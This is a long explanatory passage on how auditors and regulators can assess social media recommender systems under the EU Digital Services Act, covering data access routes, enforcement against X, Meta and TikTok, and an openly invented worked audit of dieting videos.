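The worry about company data is reasonable, because researchers study platforms using data the platforms themselves supply. They have to check it against other sources, such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Victor Alamercery, who handles DSA cases at the European Commission, acknowledged this worry at a meeting in Paris in November 2026, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

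An auditor can use test accounts to check a platform's records. KInIT's researchers could tell that likes were missing from TikTok's records only because they knew what their scripts had done. Someone who had only those records might have concluded that most of the accounts had never liked anything.

### What each level of access can support

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are trying to establish. The table starts with what anyone can see and ends with what normally only the company can do.

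| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | That a post exists, and how many likes or views it displays | Who saw it and why |
| The auditor's own accounts | What the platform recommends to an account with a known history | How many real users get a similar feed |
| Donated records | What particular people saw and did | What happened to people who didn't donate |
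| Research interface | Patterns across millions of public posts | Which users saw which posts |
| Internal data | How exposure varies across all users, and what the company's own tests found | Effects that the company never measured |
| Power to run experiments | What a change in ranking does to feeds and to people | Harms that are slower or wider than the experiment |

A higher level doesn't always replace the ones below it. A research interface (API), which lets a program fetch data directly from the platform, might supply every public dieting video, but a few hundred donated records would reveal more about what teenagers see. Test accounts remain better for isolating the effect of one action, although a platform may treat accounts differently if it recognises them as tests.

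Internal data would settle the question of scale. According to Alamercery, it can include individual users' exposure to particular content and the results of tests on algorithms. The test results are especially valuable because A/B tests can show cause. But the company chose what to test and measure. If it compared two rankings by time spent in the app, the results won't show which ranking made teenagers lose more sleep. Without a randomised test, even a company's own researchers may be unable to identify the cause, as in Meta's study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies.

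Outsiders can run some experiments themselves. Researchers have paid people to switch between X's two feeds and have reordered posts with a browser extension. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, so an auditor in Europe could also randomly assign volunteers to the personalised or the unprofiled feed on TikTok or Instagram. This would test the effect of personalisation as a whole. Testing the effect of one weight requires changing only that weight, which normally only the company can do.

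Even full access to the company may not be enough to establish harm to people the objective leaves out. Internal data could show how many neighbours saw the false accusation against the shopkeeper and how many of those views came from recommendations. But his lost sales would appear in his own accounts, which an auditor would have to ask him for.

### Audits that the platform pays for

The DSA offers two routes into a company, and both apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had designated 28 such services by 31 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

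Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of these services must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The company has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, which is far more than an outside researcher normally gets. The auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA obligations, including the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to say which it will make and justify rejecting any others.

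These audits measure compliance, so a good result doesn't mean that users are safe. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, make this point about the latest reports, which some companies had still not published by 1 December. Many of the auditors also declined to judge subjects that regulators were already investigating. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it therefore couldn't assess how well the company reduced risks in the protection of minors, transparency or the tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein, including some about how Shein explains its recommender and lets users change it.

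The auditors explained that regulators had more detailed information than the auditors could obtain. This justifies caution, but it doesn't explain why an auditor with access to the company's data can't report what that data contains. As a result, readers can learn least from a public audit about the subjects that most worry regulators. In November 2026, a month before Scott and Jahangir's article, the EU told TikTok to change its feed over what Euronews called a "rabbit hole effect" (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

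Regulators have unusually broad access. The Commission can order a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. According to Eunews (2026), the Commission's investigation of Meta drew on the company's risk assessments, data, internal documents and answers to many requests for information. But outsiders can't check most of this evidence while a case is open. Deloitte noted that the information about the Shein proceedings remained confidential to the Commission.

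The companies' reports are also becoming harder to compare from year to year. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one document, cutting the number of pages by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub and Shein changed their scoring methods too. If a company rates a risk as "high" one year and "medium" the next under a new scale, a reader can't tell whether the risk fell.

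Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an audit firm has an interest in being hired again the next year. Article 37 of the DSA has some safeguards, but they don't remove that interest. An audit firm's fee can't depend on the result, the firm can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.

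Still, some auditors have contradicted the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second consecutive year, after rejecting Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI found it hadn't shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. Both disagreements were about safeguards that an auditor can compare with a stated duty. They are weaker evidence that a paid auditor would challenge a recommender's objective, since the DSA doesn't specify what a ranking score should contain.

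### Internal data for vetted researchers

The second route, Article 40(4) of the DSA, lets researchers request data that a platform doesn't make public, provided they use it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The Commission set out the detailed rules in a delegated act in 2025, and applications opened at the end of October that year.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal and specifies the data. The application can go to the regulator in the researcher's own country or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base.
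2. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. For many of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey Report* (2025).
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
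4. The platform provides the data. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Irish regulator can later end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to protect the data, and they must show that they need both the data and the period they request. Their research must concern systemic risks or the measures against them, and they must publish the results free of charge.

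One of the first applications failed on five of the seven. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on the day the portal opened to study how paid influencers and livestreams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research interface had failed to supply, and internal material such as posts that users had reported and guidelines for enforcing the platform's rules.

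The team received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026. Its members worked full time at two universities, but the regulator found that they hadn't proved they were researchers because their documents weren't in one of its official languages. It also found too little information on the team's commercial independence, security, need for the data and publication plans. The team was refused even though two of its three members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

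Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Few researchers can easily get help from all of these people, so the high standard of proof probably favours large universities.

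By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access.

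*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk given four months later, on 16 September, by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Regulators had still approved no applications for internal data, nearly eleven months after the portal opened. They went through several rounds of questions with applicants before even considering approval. The system may work better once researchers and regulators have more practice, but it had not yet produced any evidence about a recommender.

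Applicants also have to request data without knowing exactly what exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by offering only ready-made, anonymised and aggregated datasets.

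For some questions, aggregated data would be enough. An auditor studying the dieting videos could ask how many EU users aged 13 to 17 had feeds where such videos made up more than 10%, 25% or 50% of the total in a given week. A small table of these counts would show the distribution of exposure without revealing anyone's viewing history. That should make it easier to show that the request is proportionate, although the platform might object that it has never labelled its videos this way. If it labelled them for the audit, the auditor would need a sample of the videos to check the labels.

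### Public data and the fine on X

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the DSA has required very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply directly to the platform. They can use the data to see how widely a public post spread, but not which users the recommender showed it to. Even so, most enforcement so far has been about public data.

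In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers use burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaching the DSA and said it had improved its data access tools. TikTok said it was reviewing the findings, but argued that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

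Meta later settled a different part of the same case. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced Meta's binding commitments in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. They cover how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation, and don't change researchers' access. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta provides an adequate tool for following election debates in real time, according to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

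In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data. It was the first fine under the DSA. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, set tight quotas and blocked scraping. The decision confirmed that a platform can't forbid scraping in its contracts or use prices to restrict research. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

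A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026 and described it as evidence of censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the case concerned only data already public. X was offering researchers the same access it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month.

On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised eligible researchers free access to its API, faster screening and terms of service that don't prohibit them from scraping. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points X had to take into account. X has six months, until mid-January 2027,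 to carry out the plan, and an external auditor will then check the changes.

In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the promises will last. X made them under threat of daily fines and is challenging the decision in court, where a victory could weaken the rules for every platform. A group that tracks applications to X had not recorded any researcher receiving direct access. X rejected some applicants and sent others repeated questions. Samuel argues that the best test of the new system is for researchers to apply and publish what happens.

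### Contracts, privacy and cost

Outside auditors also face obstacles that a right to data doesn't remove. Many platforms' terms of service prohibit scraping or automated accounts, and an auditor who breaks them can lose the accounts or face a lawsuit. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A US judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small research group might abandon an audit rather than pay for a legal defence. The protection that X has now promised covers only eligible researchers collecting public data.

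Companies can also withdraw access they once gave voluntarily. Twitter (now X) ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. X's paid tier would cost an auditor at least $60,000 a year and would provide public posts, but not the feeds that X shows to individual users.

Privacy is a legitimate reason to restrict some data. A record of everything a teenager watched could reveal an illness or her sexuality, and it might include posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers who request such data must show they can protect it, and they may be unable to share it with others who want to check their results. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive studies may need a new form of peer review.

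Apps also keep changing, as KInIT's team found when it reran older TikTok tests. Vetted access doesn't solve this if approval takes most of a year, since a platform may have replaced its model by the time the data arrives. Auditors could reduce the effect of the delay by keeping test accounts running while their application is under review, then comparing what the platform reports for that period with what the accounts received.

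### The UK and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a framework for researchers who study online safety in Britain, but no system is working yet. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) presents the conclusions of a taskforce whose report she led. The taskforce recommends clearer guidance on scraping soon, and later a "safe harbor" that would legally protect scraping in the public interest. It also recommends standard procedures for donating data and, eventually, an independent body that would give researchers access to data held by platforms. Boutopoulou argues that none of these should replace the others, because each supplies different data.

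Researchers in the United States have no general right to platform data like the one in Article 40, though senators have reintroduced a bill on access, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Americans have learned more about companies' internal research from lawsuits and leaks.

In a 2026 settlement with US states, Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to give teenagers default time limits and to restrict late-night use. An outside auditor could use test accounts to confirm that the limits switch on. To find out whether teenagers scroll less at night or just change the settings, the auditor would need the teenagers' donated records or Meta's data.

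## What the toolkit should measure and what result counts as a failure

Even an auditor with all of a company's data has to decide what to measure and how bad a result must be for the platform to fail the audit. The EU's case against TikTok depends on both decisions.

### The EU's case against TikTok

The case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess every year the systemic risks that arise from the design and use of their services, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), an analysis from the University of Luxembourg, stresses that these duties go beyond removing illegal content. A platform can therefore break the rules even if every video it shows is legal.

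The European Commission opened its investigation into TikTok on 19 February 2024, and two of its preliminary findings since then concern how TikTok's design affects users. In the preliminary finding of 6 February 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026), it said TikTok had not properly assessed the effects of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that the app's time limits were too easy to dismiss.

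TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. That is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show how much of that use the design causes. A test of the design's effect could compare similar teenagers with and without autoplay.

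*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reviewed documents from US lawsuits against TikTok. In the company's internal studies, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Most of the released statistics are undated and became public through the plaintiffs' experts, so TikTok may be able to add context. But they show that TikTok could measure night use, which the Commission says it disregarded.

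The second finding, of 6 November 2026, concerns the For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which TikTok recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission also found that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

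Officials described some of the evidence to journalists, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while.

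TikTok rejected this finding too. It called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok is pointing to the controls it offers, but the Commission is asking whether those controls change the feed.

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because the officials kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The published experiments on TikTok's button give each side some support. The button cut cooking videos by 84% in one test, but topics the accounts had refused returned in 5 of 15 runs after the accounts watched them again.

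The case is still open, and TikTok can contest the evidence or propose changes to avoid a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early December 2026, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

### Evidence that doesn't match the risk

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content", its term for many similar videos, could harm wellbeing even if each video followed the rules. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found three mismatches between this admission and the evidence TikTok offered.

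TikTok rated "Online Engagement Risks" as a single category, which includes excessive use, concentrated content, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A combined rating like this could fall even if one of the risks got worse. For example, reminders to take a break might reduce late-night use while users saw longer runs of dieting videos.

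Each risk needs its own rating and measure, with separate figures for minors and adults. For concentrated content, TikTok could report the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who had a week in which one sensitive subject filled more than a fifth of their feeds. For excessive use, it could report how many of them were still scrolling after midnight.

The second mismatch concerns dispersion, TikTok's technique for breaking up series of similar videos on sensitive subjects. TikTok supported its medium rating with the number of videos it had removed after users reported them. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola points out, the removal counts can't show whether someone who has seen four videos on one theme is about to get a fifth.

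A suitable measure would compare similar users with dispersion switched on and off, counting how often four videos on a theme are followed by a fifth and what share of the whole feed the theme takes up. Both counts are necessary because TikTok could avoid showing more than two dieting videos in a row and still fill two thirds of the feed with them, by showing one video on another subject after every two.

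TikTok may already have the data for this comparison. Martin cites an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, into the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes TikTok had made to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing its feeds with those of other users would show how well the changes worked.

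The third mismatch is that TikTok judged its controls by how many people used them. In the EU, 2,619,937 people had filtered out a hashtag or keyword by March 2025, about 1.5% of the 170 million users the Commission says TikTok has there. An official said 0.2% choose the feed without personalisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

Neither figure shows whether the controls work. Few people may need a filter, and those who set one may still get the same videos under other hashtags. A better measure would be the share of at-risk people who use a control, multiplied by how much it reduces their exposure to those videos.

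Facebook's and Instagram's reports give an auditor even less to check. According to Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026), they don't treat addictive design as a separate risk. Meta says that every risk it assesses can affect health, so it includes health effects in its severity scores. But readers can't separate those effects from the rest of the score.

### Turning a risk into something testable

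A risk such as "harm to mental wellbeing" is too broad to measure. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose breaking it into scenarios, short descriptions of how a platform might harm particular people. Their audit has four steps.

1. Plan: the auditors study the platform and decide whom to consult, including affected people who may not use it.
2. Define scenarios: they describe possible harms and choose which to test first.
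3. Measure: they develop several possible tests for each scenario and choose the best.
4. Evaluate: they analyse the results, recommend changes and report enough detail for others to repeat the work.

Each scenario specifies the affected party, its relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider effect on society. In one example, the affected party is a user in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. The harm is excessive exposure to videos about self-harm, which the For You recommender supplies, and the wider effect is a worsening mental health crisis among young adults.

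Meßmer and Degeling rank scenarios as high or normal priority based on how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and what the platform already does about it. They reject the common practice of multiplying a probability score by a severity score because they think probability can't be estimated objectively and that putting a number on someone's loss of self-esteem is almost cynical. Multiplying can also give very different harms the same score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rare poisoning (1 × 5) and a common annoyance (5 × 1) both score 5. Under their method, a scenario in which someone swallows a fake medicine is high priority even if it happens to few people.

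Their ranking still depends on judgement. They give normal priority to advertisements that make users insecure about their bodies, because people see similar advertisements elsewhere. An auditor who shared the Commission's concern about repetition might disagree if a platform showed one person hundreds of these advertisements.

An auditor can turn a scenario into a test by writing down the affected group, the harm, the mechanism, the measure and the access needed. For the false accusation on the neighbourhood app, the group is people named in posts, whether or not they have accounts on the app. The harm is lost trade, and the mechanism is a formula that ranks posts higher when they attract comments. The measure is shops' takings, compared between towns where the app ranks posts differently. The auditor would need access to the shops' financial records and the power to change the ranking.

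### Seven signals and their errors

The table lists seven signals an auditor can use and the most likely way each could mislead. A false alarm suggests harm where the recommender has caused none, and a missed harm is one the signal doesn't detect.

| Signal | Access needed | Main false alarm | Main missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the objective | Formula and weights in current use | A suspicious term that hardly changes real feeds | Patterns the model learned from its data |
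| Exposure in the most exposed users | Internal data, or a large sample of donated records | Harmless videos with the wrong label | One post that does great damage |
| Repetition | Test accounts or donated records | A series someone sought out, such as recovery advice | The same videos spread over a day |
| Feedback effect | Test accounts, plus records of who uses the button | A weak result because the platform ignored a test account | People who never refuse |
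| Relapse | Matched accounts followed for weeks | A real change of mind | A return after the test ends |
| Regret | Survey of a random sample of users | Regret at seeing upsetting but useful news | Harm the viewer doesn't notice or mind |
| Third-party effects | Survey of people outside the platform, or an experiment across towns | Damage from offline gossip | Victims nobody can trace |

An auditor must decide in advance which combination of signals counts as a failure. Suppose each of the seven signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless platform, and their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough, the harmless platform will fail 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of the time. If two particular signals must both raise the alarm, it will fail only 0.25% of the time. But if each of those two detects a real harm 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

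It helps to measure both exposure and effects on people, because the two measures tend to go wrong for different reasons. For example, a mislabelled video can inflate a count of dieting videos without changing what a teenager says about how she feels.

### A worked audit of dieting videos

Suppose a regulator audits a video app with 2 million users aged 13 to 17. The app, limits and results are invented. The regulator starts with a scenario.

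- Affected group: teenagers whose feeds contain many dieting videos, especially those at risk of an eating disorder.
- Harm: feeling worse about their bodies.
- Mechanism: the recommender treats watching a dieting video to the end as a reason to show more.
- Measures: exposure, the response to refusals, and a survey within a randomised experiment.
- Access: viewing records, test accounts and the power to change the ranking.

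The regulator consults doctors, teenagers who have recovered from eating disorders and the company. It then sets three limits before collecting any data.

1. Exposure: no more than 1% of teenage users may have a week in which dieting videos exceed 20% of their feed.
2. Refusal: after five presses of "Not interested", an account must get at least 70% fewer dieting videos than a matching account that only skips them. The reduction must still be at least 50% two weeks later.
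3. Effect: the share of heavily exposed teenagers who feel worse about their bodies must be less than 3 percentage points higher under the normal ranking than under one that caps dieting videos at 10% of the feed.

The app fails the scenario if it exceeds both the exposure limit and the effect limit. A good refusal result doesn't reverse that failure, but a poor one would mean the button is broken.

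The company's classifier flags 60,000 teenagers as above the 20% mark. Auditors check a random 400 of those feeds by hand and confirm 320, or 80%. About 48,000 teenagers, or 2.4%, are therefore over the mark, more than twice what the exposure limit allows. The true number could be higher, because the classifier may also have missed some feeds.

Dieting videos make up 35% of these teenagers' feeds, compared with an average of about 2% for all teenage users.

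Next, the auditors test the refusal button with 40 pairs of matching accounts. In each pair, one account uses the button on the first five dieting videos and skips any later ones, while the other skips every dieting video. Over the next two days, dieting videos make up 4% of the feed for accounts that used the button and 24% for the others. The feedback effect is 1 − 4/24, or about 83%. Two weeks later, the shares are 5% and 20%, an effect of 75%, and the button passes the test.

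But the company's records show that only 3% of the heavily exposed teenagers pressed it on a dieting video during the following month. Even if it worked as well for them as for the test accounts, the reduction across the group would be

0.03 × 83% ≈ 2.5%,

or about one dieting video in 40. Many of the other teenagers want to see the videos, so a more visible button might not help them.

To measure the effect on teenagers, the regulator has the company introduce the capped feed to all 48,000 in random order over four weeks. This gives the auditors a comparison group without denying anyone the cap for long, and an ethics board approves the plan. Shortly before the last group gets the cap, the auditors survey 2,000 teenagers who have had it for at least two weeks and 2,000 who are still waiting for it. They ask whether anything on the app made them feel worse about their bodies in the past seven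 days. Nearly everyone answers, and 18% of those with the cap say yes, compared with 24% of those without it.

The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.5, so even the low end is above the limit. If the teenagers surveyed are typical of the 48,000, the normal ranking makes about 2,900 more of them feel worse about their bodies each week than the capped one would.

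The app fails. Its button works for people who press it, but the company can't cite the 83% as evidence that it has dealt with the risk, because 97% of the affected teenagers didn't press it. Making the cap permanent would address the harm directly.

Before the company does that, the auditors check whether the cap hurts anyone else. They find that views of videos by people recovering from eating disorders have fallen by 30%, because the classifier mislabels many of them as dieting videos. Meßmer and Degeling warn that platforms can suppress mental health videos meant to support people. The company keeps the cap but has to retrain the classifier, and the regulator adds a new scenario for these creators.

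If the survey had instead found that 22% of teenagers with the cap and 23% of those without it felt worse, the difference would have been 1 percentage point, with an interval from about −1.6 to 3.6. That interval includes both no effect and effects above the limit of 3. The app would still have broken the exposure limit, but the auditors couldn't have said whether it had broken the effect limit. The verdict would then depend on whether the audit required proof that the effect was above the limit or proof that it wasn't.

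### Who should set the limit

The DSA requires measures to be effective but doesn't specify how large an effect is enough. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, objects in a client briefing that neither the law nor official guidance makes clear which risks of this kind platforms must assess. The DSA mentions addictive design only in its recitals, introductory text with no legal force of its own. The firm argues that companies should know with reasonable certainty how to comply.

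Without an official limit, companies set their own. TikTok wrote in its risk report that it adjusts its "risk tolerance" for repeated videos as new information arrives, but didn't say how much repetition it tolerates. The US court documents contain more precise figures. TikTok classed more than six hours of use a day as "objective harmful usage", according to an expert's account that Chapman and Steinberg cite.

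According to the same documents, TikTok's leadership would accept screen-time tools only if they reduced the time that groups such as minors spent on the app by no more than 5%. One in ten users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on the app, and 5% of that is about 12 minutes. In randomised tests, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok was right to measure time spent, but a limit meant to protect minors would have set a minimum reduction rather than a maximum.

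Companies therefore shouldn't set the limits they must meet to pass. Regulators could set them for each scenario after consulting clinicians, independent researchers and the people affected. There is less agreement about what form the limits should take.

A fixed limit, such as the 20% mark in the invented audit, answers the objection about legal certainty. It also lets regulators compare platforms and track one platform over time. But any precise number is partly arbitrary, and companies can aim just below it. The invented app could pass the exposure test by holding all 48,000 feeds at 19%. The Commission keeps its methods secret to prevent gaming, but this leaves companies unsure what they have to achieve. A regulator could instead publish the limit and keep only the details of its test accounts secret.

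Comparing the personalised feed with one without personalisation avoids choosing a single acceptable level of exposure for every subject. For example, a regulator might say that personalisation must not double a teenager's exposure to dieting videos. The comparison helps to show what the ranking contributes to a harm, but it is less useful for deciding how much harm is acceptable, because it can miss a harm that grows in both feeds. If a trend raises the share of dieting videos from 1% to 10% in the feed without personalisation and from 2% to 20% in the personalised one, the ratio stays at 2. Companies also control the feed without personalisation, and since almost nobody chooses it, they have little reason to keep it free of harmful videos.

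The third position is that the company should have to prove its safeguards work. A Commission official said that TikTok's measures must have a real effect and so far don't, according to 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* ("The European Commission accused TikTok of having an addictive algorithm"), but that doesn't settle who has to prove it. Chapman and Steinberg argue that the platforms clearly have the data to support their claims. Given the unclear survey result, the invented app would pass if the regulator had to prove a rise of at least 3 points, but fail if the company had to rule one out. Putting the burden on the company would give it a reason to run a larger study, whereas it would benefit from a small, inconclusive one if the burden were on the regulator.

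No company can prove that its feed is harmless in every respect, which is a good reason to limit the burden of proof to named scenarios with published limits. The company would then have to show only that a particular harm to a particular group was below a stated level.

The burden of proof could also depend on the consequence. The Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court, which justifies requiring strong evidence before a fine. But a child who was 13 when the Commission opened the TikTok case is now 15 or 16. A regulator could require a company to test a remedy as soon as exposure passes the limit, and fine the company only if it refuses or fails to reduce harm that the test shows.

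Lawmakers could also regulate the objective directly. In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which Martin reports would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. An auditor could check compliance from the formula without waiting for anyone to be hurt. But if the word "solely" lets a company comply by adding a harm penalty as small as the one in the neighbourhood app, the order of the feed might hardly change.

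Limits are hardest to set for harms to people outside the platform. Doctors can advise on how much distress is serious for a teenager, but no comparable standard exists for how much trade a shopkeeper may lose to a false accusation. A regulator could start by setting a deadline for the company's response. When a person named in a post complains that it accuses them of a crime, the app would have a day to stop recommending the post and could not resume until someone had reviewed it. This would apply whether or not the person has an account. The auditor could then file test complaints about posts written for the purpose and count how many of those posts the app was still recommending a day later.
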